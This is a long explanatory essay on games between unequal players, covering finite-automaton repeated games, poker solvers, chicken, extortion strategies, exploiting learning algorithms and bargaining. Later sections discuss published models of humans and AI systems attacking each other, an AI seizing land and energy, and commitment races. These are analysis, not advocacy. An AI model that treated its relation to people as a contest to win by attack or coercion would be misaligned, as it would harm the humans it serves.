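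Suppose the weaker player has n states and the stronger player has many more. They play the same zero-sum game forever, and each wants the best long-run average payoff. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991), a working paper later published in 1993, proves two results about this contest. The first is that the stronger player gains almost nothing if its size grows more slowly than exponentially in n. The advantage of an opponent with n² states, or even n¹⁰⁰, shrinks to zero as n grows.

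The weaker player can defend itself by drawing n moves at random before the match, using the minimax probabilities. During the match it plays through this list again and again, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose the game is matching pennies, the list has 1,000 coin tosses and the opponent has a million states. Each time the list starts again, the opponent is in one of those states, which fixes how it will guess and how it will react to what it sees. From any one starting state, the chance of guessing at least 600 of 1,000 random tosses is less than three in a billion. Multiplying by a million shows that the chance of there being any starting state from which the opponent guesses that many is less than 0.3%. So with probability above 99.7%, the opponent will guess less than 60% of the list correctly whatever state it starts in, however many times the list repeats.

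The opponent can't memorize the list, because a million states are only enough to distinguish the possible results of about 20 tosses.

Ben-Porath's other result concerns an opponent that is exponentially larger, with more than about e^(c × n × ln n) states for some constant c. That opponent can beat every n-state machine by guessing which one it faces and correcting the guess. At matching pennies there are 2ⁿ × n²ⁿ machines with n states, which for ten states is about 10²³. The stronger player has them all on a list and proceeds as follows:

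1. It assumes that it is facing the first machine on the list, and plays the best reply to each move that machine would make.
2. If the real opponent makes a different move, the guess was wrong. The stronger player goes on to the next machine that fits everything it has seen, and starts from the state that machine would now be in.
3. It continues until no further move contradicts the guess.

Every wrong guess removes at least one machine from a finite list, so the wrong guesses must eventually stop. After that, the stronger player predicts every move correctly, and at matching pennies it wins every round. It may still not know which machine it is facing, because two different machines can behave identically from then on. The weaker player's random choice of machine no longer protects it, because the method works against every machine on the list.

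In Ben-Porath's proof, the stronger player needs n states for each machine on the list, or about 10²⁴ to beat a ten-state opponent. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) uses a method that needs far fewer states and doesn't identify the opponent. In a simplified version, the stronger player makes 11 random moves against a ten-state machine and has a 1 in 2,048 chance of winning all 11 rounds. If it does, the machine must have started two of those rounds in the same state, because it has only ten. The stronger player can then keep repeating the moves it made between those two points, and the machine will keep going through the same states and losing every round.

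The stronger player can't see which two rounds those were, but there are only 55 possible pairs. If a string of moves or a choice of pair fails, it tries another. It therefore needs a size of about 2ⁿ times a fixed power of n.

Neyman and Spencer show that an opponent needs roughly 2ⁿ states to fully predict an n-state machine at matching pennies. An opponent with (2.001)ⁿ states can predict nearly every move, and one with (1.999)ⁿ does almost as well. For rock-paper-scissors, the threshold is 3ⁿ because there are three moves. Makarov's *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) proves a sharp version for odds and evens, which is matching pennies played with fingers. To win all but a finite number of rounds against every n-state machine, a player needs about 2ⁿ states, and 2ⁿ times a fixed power of n are enough. Makarov later acknowledged that others had already proved the main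 results in a more general form.

A machine can have exponentially more states than its opponent and still need little memory. A computer with b bits of memory has 2ᵇ possible states, so a machine with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states needs only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The player with a list of 1,000 coin tosses is safe from an opponent with a million states, which has 20 bits of memory. But a cheap phone could record the whole list on the first pass and win every round from the second pass onwards. Ben-Porath's first result therefore gives a person very little protection against a computer, unless the person draws a new list before the old one runs out.

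A weaker player may be able to guarantee more in a shorter match. According to Neyman and Spencer, an opponent with unlimited memory can predict an n-state player almost completely when the match lasts much longer than n ln n rounds (about 7,000 rounds for 1,000 states). Neyman has conjectured that the extra memory is worth almost nothing in matches much shorter than that.

All these results let players use memory up to a limit without reducing their payoffs. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2018) studies players whose payoffs fall with each memory state they use. It leaves open whether zero-sum games still have a single value under those conditions. If these games don't, the result could depend on which player has more computing power.

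### Setting a problem instead of solving one

In some games the weaker player can win, not just avoid losing, because its part of the game is much easier than the opponent's.

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) analyses a game in which Alice names a whole number and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. In classical game theory, Bob always wins because he can try every possibility. In practice, Alice can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a fraction of a second, and nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover them in a human lifetime.

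To bring the theory into line with practice, Fortnow and Santhanam discount each player's payoff by a tiny fraction for every step that player computes. Before the discount, the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. The discount per step is smaller for a player with a faster computer. If both players' payoffs halve every second, and Alice's computer does a million steps a second while Bob's does a trillion, then the discount per step is about 10⁻⁶ for Alice and 10⁻¹² for Bob.

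The two discounts then shrink together as computers improve, and Bob's speed is always limited to some fixed power of Alice's. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that Alice has a winning equilibrium if and only if there is a quick way to produce numbers that are hard to factor on average. She names a random number about as long as she can write down before the discount noticeably reduces her payoff. Bob's best reply is to give up immediately and take a payoff of 1, because by the time he found the factors, the payoff of 2 would be worth almost nothing. If factoring is easy, Bob wins in every equilibrium.

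Before any penalty for time, the players' payoffs always add up to 3, so their interests are as opposed as in a zero-sum game. Bob can be a million times faster than Alice and still lose if his task is much harder than hers. The same difference in difficulty lets a laptop encrypt a message that a data centre can't read.

The result assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. A large enough quantum computer could factor quickly, and a superhuman AI might find a faster method on ordinary computers. The result also weakens if Bob may write a new program for each level of computing speed. He can then store a table of the factors of every number Alice might name, and she loses her winning equilibrium in one of the paper's stricter senses. That table would be impossibly large in practice, but in the theory only the computation used to run Bob's program counts, not the program's size.

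### What the guarantee requires

A minimax strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, but it can't help someone who has agreed to play a game whose value to them is poor. In Connect Four, for example, the second player loses every game against a perfect opponent, even when playing perfectly.

The person must also know the rules exactly. Suppose a win with rock gains the winner two points instead of one and loses the other player two. A player who rolls the die as before now loses an average of a third of a point a round to someone who always plays rock, because rock beats scissors for 2 and loses to paper for only 1. The minimax strategy under these rules is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each, which again gives an average score of zero whatever the opponent plays.

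A weaker player also needs enough randomness. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) shows that each player needs n random coin tosses to play n rounds of matching pennies at equilibrium. With fewer tosses, the players can only reach an approximate equilibrium. If each has 900 tosses for 1,000 rounds, then even in the best approximate equilibrium a player could gain 0.1 a round by changing strategy. Roughly, a player who has run out of tosses has to use some rule for the other 100 rounds, and a sufficiently powerful opponent will work out the rule. Cryptographic programs can stretch a short secret key into a long sequence that looks random to any opponent with limited computing power, but their safety depends on assumptions like the one about factoring.

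The random choices have to stay private until both sides have moved. In 2012, engineers at the University of Tokyo demonstrated a robot hand that won every round of rock-paper-scissors, and it would have won even against someone choosing at random. It used a high-speed camera to recognize the shape the person's hand was forming, and made the winning shape so quickly that the two moves seemed simultaneous.

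In some games, a player's memory also has to be private. The best-known example is the Big Match, in which one player guesses each day whether the other has chosen 0 or 1, scoring 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The first time the player guesses 1, that day's score repeats forever. A player who keeps suitable private notes can guarantee an average of nearly one half. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) shows that if the player's memory is finite and the opponent can read it, the player can't guarantee more than a negligible amount, even by randomizing each guess. The same limit would apply to a person whose opponent could read their notes.

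Lastly, the strategy has to be small enough to find and use. By Zermelo's theorem chess has a minimax strategy, which needs no randomness because both players see the whole board, but nobody has found it. Computers have worked out the result of every position only up to seven pieces, kings included. From such a position, a person who could consult those tables would get at least the result of perfect play against any opponent, but the difficult part is reaching a good position without them.

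### Poker

Poker lies between rock-paper-scissors and chess. Its players need to randomize because their cards are hidden, and current computers can solve its smaller versions.

A game with a single bet shows how the minimax theorem applies. There is £100 in the pot, and Ann is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand. Only Ann knows which. She can bet £100 or check, which means she bets nothing and the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, Ben can either call by matching the £100 or fold and give up the pot.

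Ann's minimax strategy is to bet every winning hand and to bet a losing hand only if a coin toss lands heads. A third of her bets are then bluffs. If Ben calls, he wins £200 a third of the time and loses £100 otherwise, so on average he breaks even by calling. Ann averages £75 a hand however often he calls. If she never bluffed, he could fold to every bet and hold her to £50.

Ben can also guarantee himself an average of £25 by calling half the time, which limits Ann's average to £75. An ideal rational agent in his seat could do no better against Ann's strategy. In a real match the players change seats after every hand, so the value of the two seats together is zero.

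Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has more than ten trillion decision points, even when interchangeable suits are treated as the same. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), Michael Bowling and colleagues presented Cepheus, a program that plays the game almost perfectly. Cepheus trained by playing against itself and reducing its regret at every decision point. When both players do this in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach minimax strategies. After about 900 years of processor time spread over many machines, Cepheus had an exploitability of less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. If the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, is £10, a perfect opponent would win less than a penny a hand from Cepheus on average.

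Those figures hold no matter who uses the strategy. A person who could look up Cepheus's probabilities and roll dice to follow them would have the same protection against any superhuman AI. Without a way to look them up, a person would have to memorize far more than anyone can.

No-limit hold'em lets players bet any amount they have, which makes the game much larger than limit hold'em. One common version has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. In January 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands of this version against four leading professionals and won by an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand. It had computed a rough strategy for the whole game beforehand and filled in the details during play. At night it fixed weaknesses the professionals had been probing.

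The match showed that Libratus could beat strong people, but not that it was safe from every opponent. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested some other no-limit programs of the time with a method that searches for an opponent's weaknesses. The programs had done well in competitions against one another, but they lost more to this method than they would have lost by folding every hand.

The full game is still too large to write out a complete strategy, so programs for games of this kind look only a few moves ahead and estimate what will happen after that. Earlier methods for exploiting weak opponents assumed perfect play beyond that point, so they missed any later mistakes. The method from Milec and colleagues lets each side choose from a short list of complete strategies for the rest of the game, and the weak opponent's list includes the way it is known to play. In tests on poker and Battleship,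 this method more than doubled the winnings against opponents who made their mistakes late.

A no-limit poker player has a crude way to limit their losses, which is to fold every hand. With two players, they then lose only the forced bets, an average of 0.75 big blinds a hand, and no opponent can make them lose more. The professionals lost about a fifth of that to Libratus, but this figure comes from one match against one program, and an opponent that knew their habits better might have won more from them.

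## Commitment, bargaining and trade between unequal players

A poker player who folds every hand limits their losses but can't profit. In a general-sum game, the weaker side can sometimes gain from its weakness. In the game of chicken, the simplest example, two drivers speed towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. The person's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | AI swerves | AI goes straight |
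|---|---|---|
| Person swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Person goes straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the AI predicts the person's choice perfectly and then picks its best response. If the person swerves, the AI goes straight and the person gets 2. If the person goes straight, the AI swerves, since 2 is better than 0, and the person gets 4. The person should therefore go straight. The AI's foresight leaves it with 2, whereas two drivers who can't predict each other average about 2.7 each at the equilibrium in which both randomize.

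The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Against an ordinary opponent, a driver who has committed to going straight has to make that visible, for instance by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A perfect predictor would know without being shown, but it would also recognize a bluff, so the commitment works only for a driver who really won't swerve.

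Going straight can be the better choice even if the predictor is sometimes wrong. If the predictor is right with probability r, the person's average payoff is 4r from going straight and 3 − r from swerving, so going straight is better whenever r is above 0.6. This threshold depends heavily on how bad a crash is. If each driver's payoff from a crash were −100 instead of 0, the predictor would have to be right more than 98% of the time for going straight to be better.

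### The tyranny of the weak

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, proved a general version of this for games that two players repeat forever. The stronger player has no limits, but the weaker player must use a finite automaton, the kind of fixed-memory machine that Ben-Porath and Neyman studied. The machine must also be connected, meaning that the opponent can move it from any state to any other through some sequence of moves.

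Their first result is that the stronger player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every connected machine. Roughly, the player works out which machine it is facing, steers that machine into the most profitable cycle of moves and stays there. Fortnow and Whang explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that the machine has to be connected because it could otherwise be "vengeful" and punish the stronger player forever for a harmless early move, made before that player had learned anything.

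In some games, the weaker player can exploit the stronger player's use of this dominant strategy, a tactic Gilboa and Samet call "blackmail". Knowing that the opponent will learn its machine and adapt, the weaker player picks the machine for which the opponent's best response gives the weaker player the highest payoff. In chicken, a one-state machine that always goes straight is enough. The stronger player discovers this and swerves from then on, averaging 2 a round while the weaker player averages 4.

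They also show that nothing similar happens in zero-sum games, where the stronger player can push the automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, the most it can guarantee itself. This holds even if the weaker player can choose any finite automaton. Neither player can threaten to hurt both sides, because any loss to one is a gain to the other.

These results concern averages over an endless match, and learning can take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for the prisoner's dilemma that betrays until its opponent happens to play a secret sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the opponent betrays it. A machine with 31 states can have a secret 30 moves long. Any search method will miss some secret for the first billion rounds, during which the opponent earns at most 1 a round instead of 4. Learning is much faster in matching pennies, where a machine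 has no way to reward or punish its opponent.

Seeman (2013), in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, obtains a related result without automata. Two players receive a large number to factor. A player who factors it gets 1. If only one player factors it, the other gets 3, and if neither does, each loses 10. Player 1 has an ordinary computer that can't factor the number, and Player 2 has a quantum computer that can. Player 2 therefore has to factor it, and Player 1 gets 3. If someone gives Player 1 a quantum computer too, the game has two more equilibria, and Player 1 gets only 1 in each. Seeman concludes that Player 1 would refuse the free computer.

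That conclusion rests on comparing the worst equilibria, since Player 1 could still get 3 after the upgrade. But in Seeman's second example, the only equilibrium gets worse. A subsidy worth 2 for choosing one action reduces a player's payoff from 3 to 0. The player would never choose that action without the subsidy, and the other player has to adapt to that. The subsidy makes the player always choose it, and the other player takes advantage.

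Seeman proves that raising a player's payoffs never leaves that player worse off in equilibrium if the original game is constant-sum, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to the same total. In other games the improvement can hurt the player, but only if the other side knows about it. Neyman had shown that extra information can't hurt a player if nobody else knows the player has it, and Seeman argues that people sometimes pretend to be less able than they are for much the same reason.

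### Who commits first

A stronger player can make commitments too. A superhuman AI could run a program that goes straight whatever it predicts the person will do, and show the person the program. The person would then get 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight. If the person has already committed to going straight by throwing out the steering wheel, both players crash.

It matters who commits first, and whether the other side finds out while it can still react. In Seeman's game, Player 2 could answer by smashing the quantum computer, but then nobody could factor the number and each would lose 10. The advantage goes to whoever lost the ability first. Human limits meet both conditions, because they are older than any AI and nobody suspects people of faking them. For example, no one has to prove that they can't factor a 600-digit number in their head. Stubbornness is a weaker commitment, because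 a stubborn person could still change their mind.

An AI may be able to prove what it will do by revealing its code, which no person can do. Its designers can also anticipate stubborn people and build it never to yield to anyone who commits in order to exploit its foresight. If people believe this, they back down, so the policy hurts the AI only when it meets someone who hasn't heard of it or doesn't care.

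Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, described the resulting danger in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). Each side has a reason to commit first, even before it has thought very carefully, so the two commitments may clash. There is no theorem showing that the weaker side wins such a race. A person who thinks the AI has already made up its mind should go straight only if they are more than two-thirds sure that it will swerve, because otherwise swerving gives a better result on average.

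Players also have to maintain a commitment when it seems to have no effect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players can sustain cooperation by each threatening to betray forever after a single betrayal. Chen (2010) points out in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* that a player who drops this unused threat to save memory gives the other a reason to start betraying.

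### Extortion by a four-line rule

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a subtler form of pressure in the prisoner's dilemma, decades after the game had become a standard subject of research. They use the usual payoffs, in which two cooperators get 3 each and two betrayers get 1 each. If only one player betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

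In one of their strategies, the extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the probability in the second column. The last column gives (extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (victim's payoff − 1) for that round.

| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change from last round | Payoff comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −13 |
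| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both betrayed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column treats cooperating as 1 and betraying as 0, so a drop from certain cooperation to 22/26 is a change of −4/26. Over a long match these changes must average out to zero, because the extortioner can't switch to cooperation more often than they switch away from it, give or take one. In every row the last column is 26 times the third, so it must average zero too. Therefore, whatever the victim does,

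extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (victim's average − 1).

A victim who always cooperates gets 1.91 a round, and the extortioner gets 3.73. Both players get only 1 if the victim always betrays or plays tit for tat, which means copying the extortioner's last move and normally does well in this game. The victim can earn more than 1 only by letting the extortioner gain three times as much above 1. Press and Dyson also simulated an extortioner who demanded five times the victim's gain, against a victim that kept making small changes to raise its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, the victim ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 a round while the extortioner earned 3.94.

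Finding this strategy took clever mathematics, but using it takes only a table and a source of random numbers. A person could use it against a superhuman AI as easily as the AI could use it against a person. The defence is to recognise the extortion and refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusal is pointless if the extortioner has fixed the strategy and, as they put it, "gone to lunch". The extortioner is then in the same position as the driver in chicken who has no steering wheel.

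Press and Dyson also claim that a longer memory gives a player no advantage. They prove that if one player remembers only the last round, then for every long-memory strategy the other might use, there is a short-memory strategy that produces the same scores. This is compatible with Ben-Porath's result that a player with enough extra memory can beat any fixed machine, because the two results cover different opponents. Ben-Porath's machines have hidden states, which the stronger player has to infer from a long record of play. Press and Dyson's short-memory player reacts only to the last round, which both sides can see, so its opponent has no hidden state to infer.

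Memory is still useful in practice despite their theorem, because the equivalent short-memory strategy depends on who the opponent is, and a player needs some record of past rounds to identify the opponent. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) tested 164 strategies in simulated populations where successful strategies replace unsuccessful ones. Strategies with long memories outperformed many strategies that do well against a single opponent.

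Extortioners have a particular problem in populations, because two who meet hold each other to a payoff of 1 per round. According to *The Art of War*, strategies of Press and Dyson's type are generally unstable under evolution, but can work if players can recognize their opponents and adjust. No one has found a strategy that does well everywhere, either. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) entered 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments, and none did well across all the settings.

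### Exploiting a player who learns

Multiplicative weights, the learning method that keeps a player's regret low at rock-paper-scissors, can be exploited when the game is not zero-sum. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study a game between a learner who uses such a method and an optimizer who knows the method. Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the optimizer could get by announcing a strategy and letting the learner choose a best response. In chicken, for example, the Stackelberg value is 4.

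The following game is their example with one small payoff rounded to 0.1. The optimizer's payoff comes first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom against Right. But if it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

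Now suppose the match lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner, starting with Left, always plays whichever action would have earned it the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds, by which point Left would have earned the learner 50, Middle −500 and Right 0. The optimizer then plays Bottom for the rest of the match. After about 50 rounds Left loses its lead, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is now the best action, but its total has to climb from −500 and catches up with Right's only as the match ends. The optimizer collects 2 a round for about 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 a round over the whole match, whereas open commitment would have earned it nothing.

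The learner ends with a total of about 0. Always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have earned −450. So the learner has no regret by the usual measure, even though it missed about 450 points by playing Right instead of Middle. Deng and colleagues show that the same trick works on multiplicative weights and other common methods that favour whatever has done best on average. It can also work on a person who sticks with whatever has the best record so far.

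They find three conditions, each of which prevents the optimizer from beating the Stackelberg value in the long run. The first two are that the game is constant-sum and that the learner has only two actions. In any other game, the learner needs a method with no *swap regret*. To pass this stricter test, the rounds in which the learner played each action are checked separately, and no other action should have done better in those rounds. The learner in the example fails because Middle would have done much better in the rounds when they played Right.

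Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews a way to convert any ordinary no-regret method into one with no swap regret. Roughly, it runs a separate copy of the method for each action and evaluates each copy on the rounds in which its action is played. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that weaker guarantees are not enough in general, because for any learner without low swap regret there is a game in which an optimizer beats the Stackelberg value by a steady amount per round.

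However, this only limits the optimizer to what it could have earned by committing openly, which may already be bad for the learner. If a driver always goes straight, a learner with no swap regret will learn to swerve, and will average 2 to the driver's 4.

### What each side gets if talks fail

Suppose a person and an AI can produce something worth 100 together, and have to agree how to divide it. If they don't agree, the person gets 10 elsewhere and the AI gets 60. These amounts are their *outside options*.

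The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950. He listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should satisfy, such as wasting nothing and treating players in identical positions identically. He proved that only one rule satisfies them all, which is to maximize the product of the two players' gains over their outside options. Here the person's share x should maximize

(x − 10) × (100 − x − 60).

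The maximum is at x = 25. The outside options add up to 70 of the 100, and the players split the remaining 30 equally, so the person gets 25 and the AI gets 75.

The AI gets the larger share only because it has the better outside option. Its superior intelligence has no direct effect on the split. If the person could get 30 elsewhere instead of 10, the split would be 35 to 65. If the AI could get 90 on its own, there would be no surplus to share and the person would get only 10. If it could get more than 90, it would have no reason to deal.

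Nash's conditions assume equally skilled bargainers, which is doubtful when one of them is superhuman. If the AI could negotiate 90% of the surplus for itself, the person would get 13. But even a very bad negotiator can get at least 10, the value of their outside option, provided they know what it is worth and are free to take it. An opponent who could deceive them about that value, or take the option away, could push them below 10.

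### Bargaining in the shadow of conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider a case in which each side can take away the other's outside option. They model humans and AI systems with conflicting goals as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. They argue that this is, by default, a prisoner's dilemma in which attacking is the equivalent of betraying.

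To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose peace gives the humans 25 and the AI 75, as in Nash's solution, and open conflict gives the humans 10 and the AI 60. A surprise attack by the humans gives them 40 and the AI 20, while a surprise attack by the AI gives it 85 and the humans nothing. The humans then do better by attacking, whether the AI is peaceful (40 instead of 25) or attacks them (10 instead of 0). The AI also does better by attacking, whether the humans are peaceful (85 instead of 75) or attack it (60 instead of 20).

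Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that they can trade with humans. If trade adds 20 to each side's payoff from peace, the humans get 45 and the AI gets 95, and attacking a peaceful partner no longer benefits either side. They argue that a right not to be harmed would do little by itself, because it doesn't create these gains from trade.

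With these payoffs, peace becomes an equilibrium, but war is one too, because each side should still attack if it expects the other to. The argument also requires the gains from trade to exceed the gains from victory. If a surprise attack would give the AI 100 a year permanently, 95 a year from peace wouldn't be enough. Repeated dealings don't solve this, because the loser of a final war can't retaliate in the next round.

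The model treats each side as a single rational actor that knows the payoffs, which may not hold. Humanity can't sign a contract as one party, and a single government or company might attack while the others kept the peace. Goldstein himself also applies a standard theory of why states fight in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He argues that the sides may misjudge each other's strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and that rapid changes in strength would make promises hard to believe.

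Changes in strength cause a problem even if both sides are perfectly rational. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 a year, and their outside options are 30 for the humans and 40 for the AI this year, but 5 and 80 from next year on. Nash's solution gives the humans 45 this year and 12.5 in each later year. If fighting now would secure them 30 a year permanently, they would be ahead by the end of the second year. The AI would promise them more than 30 a year to prevent this, since fighting would leave it with only 40. But the humans know that it will have a strong incentive to renegotiate next year. This seems to be a bigger problem for the model than irrationality, because trading rights help only if someone can later enforce them against the stronger side.

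Current AI agents don't closely fit the model's rational actor either. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) cites several experiments in which language models departed from expected utility theory. Kang instead describes AI agents as samplers, which form beliefs about what an opponent might be doing, pick one possibility at random in proportion to how likely it seems, and respond to that.

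Kang proves that, under certain assumptions, agents of this kind still end up close to an equilibrium if they repeat a game forever. In simulations, the model Qwen 3.5-27B played five repeated games against copies of itself, and the results agreed with the theory. This gives some support for using equilibrium models for AI agents that aren't ideally rational. It gives less reason to expect peace, because war is also an equilibrium and could end the game before the players had learned much.

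### Comparative advantage and its limit

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on humans having something worth trading for, even when an AI is better at everything. The law of comparative advantage explains how this is possible. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 units of good A or 100 units of good B, while a person can make 1 unit of A or 4 units of B. To make one unit of B, the AI gives up one unit of A, while the person gives up only a quarter of a unit of A.

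Any price between 0.25 and 1 unit of A per unit of B therefore benefits both. At a price of 0.5, the person spends the hour making 4 B and trades them for 2 A, twice the 1 A they could have made in that time. The AI also gains, because it gives 2 A for goods it could have made only by forgoing 4 A.

However, the AI saves only 2 A, which it could have made in 72 seconds. If finding the person, explaining the job and checking the work take the AI longer than that, the trade isn't worth making at this price. The person's gain may also be too small. Someone who needs 3 A an hour to live can't survive on 2, even though 2 is twice what they could make alone. At the best possible price they would earn 4.

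Economists and AI writers have argued since 2024 about how serious this limit is. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), by the economics writer Noah Smith, takes a hopeful view. It argues that computing power will always be limited, so people will reserve it for its most valuable uses and leave other work to humans, possibly at high wages. Smith grants that AI could compete with people for energy and other resources, and suggests that governments could restrict how much it uses.

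Replying to such arguments in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett points out that comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade but not a wage anyone can live on. If AI workers multiply much faster than land and other inputs, each extra worker adds less output, and wages fall. Suppose A is food and all the farmland is in use. Extra copies of the AI can't produce more food, so they make B. If a copy costs the equivalent of 10 A an hour to run, competition pushes the price of B down towards 0.1 A. The person's 4 B then buy only 0.4 A. They could still grow 1 A an hour, but only if they had their own land. Barnett notes that people might live well on income from property or public support, even if their labour was worth very little.

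In *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that the law of comparative advantage assumes the parties either trade or leave each other alone. A much stronger party might gain more by taking the weaker one's land and energy than by trading with it.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a conclusion between Smith's and Barnett's. In his model, once AI can do all economically valuable work, wages settle at the value of the computing power that could do the same job. Wages need not be low, because computing power may be valuable, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero and human work stops mattering much to the economy.

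Smith and Barnett disagree mainly about what will be scarce. If computing power is the bottleneck, an AI's time is expensive and human work still pays well. If land or energy is the bottleneck, AI labour is cheap and people need to own some of the land or energy. A person's property may therefore be a better outside option in bargaining than their skills, as long as other parties respect their ownership.

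### When one side has the better negotiator

Researchers have begun to measure what a weaker negotiator loses, usually by having two AI agents bargain, each on behalf of a person. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) had language models negotiate the prices of 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the product's wholesale cost.

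OpenAI's o3 got the best results overall, and GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the test, did worst as both buyer and seller. When Zhu and colleagues paired a weaker agent with a stronger one, weaker buyers paid about 2% more than stronger buyers would have, and weaker sellers lost up to about 14% of their profit. Some agents also made mistakes that had little to do with the opponent's skill. They went over the buyer's budget or paid more than the listed price.

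Nobody in that experiment had real money at stake, so it couldn't show whether the losers would notice. Anthropic tested this in *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 of its employees, each with a $100 budget, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions, some people had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, without knowing which.

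The stronger model got $2.68 more for an item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the average price was about $20. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. People rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale.

The sums were small, the traders were colleagues, and AI systems negotiated for both sides, so the experiment doesn't measure how an unaided person would fare against a superhuman AI. But it shows how a person can lose steadily in a general-sum game without feeling cheated. Every seller got a price their agent had accepted, and nobody could see what the better model would have got for the same item.

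## What a handicap is worth against a superhuman player

Extra pieces in chess can be worth more than skill, as a good outside option can be in bargaining. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how many it takes. With a rating of about 1100, titotal played Stockfish 14, which had an estimated rating of 3549. The rating formula gives titotal less than one chance in a million on even terms, so titotal removed various pieces from Stockfish's side.

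| Missing from Stockfish's side | Material, titotal to Stockfish | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | 2 wins in the 4 games described |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | 1 win in about 50 games |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | No wins in a few games |

The material column uses the usual values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

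titotal's plan was to leave nothing undefended and to swap pieces at every opportunity. An even swap doesn't change the size of the lead, but it makes the lead larger in proportion. With an extra queen, titotal started with 30% more material than Stockfish. After swapping off all the knights and bishops, the count would be 27 to 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces left for setting traps.

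An extra rook helped much less than its 5 points suggest. Rooks start in the corner and usually join the game late, so titotal in effect played the opening on even terms. By the time the rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the material.

titotal used these results to answer Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared a human fight against a far more intelligent AI to an amateur's chess game against a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in discussing the details because the superior player would win. titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish with an extra queen, and that some imbalances of resources are too large for any intelligence to overcome.

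The figure for two bishops comes from only four games. A bigger problem is that Stockfish's developers never designed it to play at a disadvantage against people.

### Moves that work against people

Stockfish picks its moves as if the opponent will reply with the best moves Stockfish can find. This approximates minimax play well but is a poor way to rescue a lost position against a human.

Suppose a program is a knight down and has two possible moves. The first leaves it 3 pawns' worth behind whatever the opponent does. The second leaves it 4 behind if the opponent finds the one good reply, and level otherwise. A program that expects perfect replies picks the first. But if people miss the good reply 40% of the time, the second move leaves the program behind by an average of only

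(0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 0) = 2.4 pawns.

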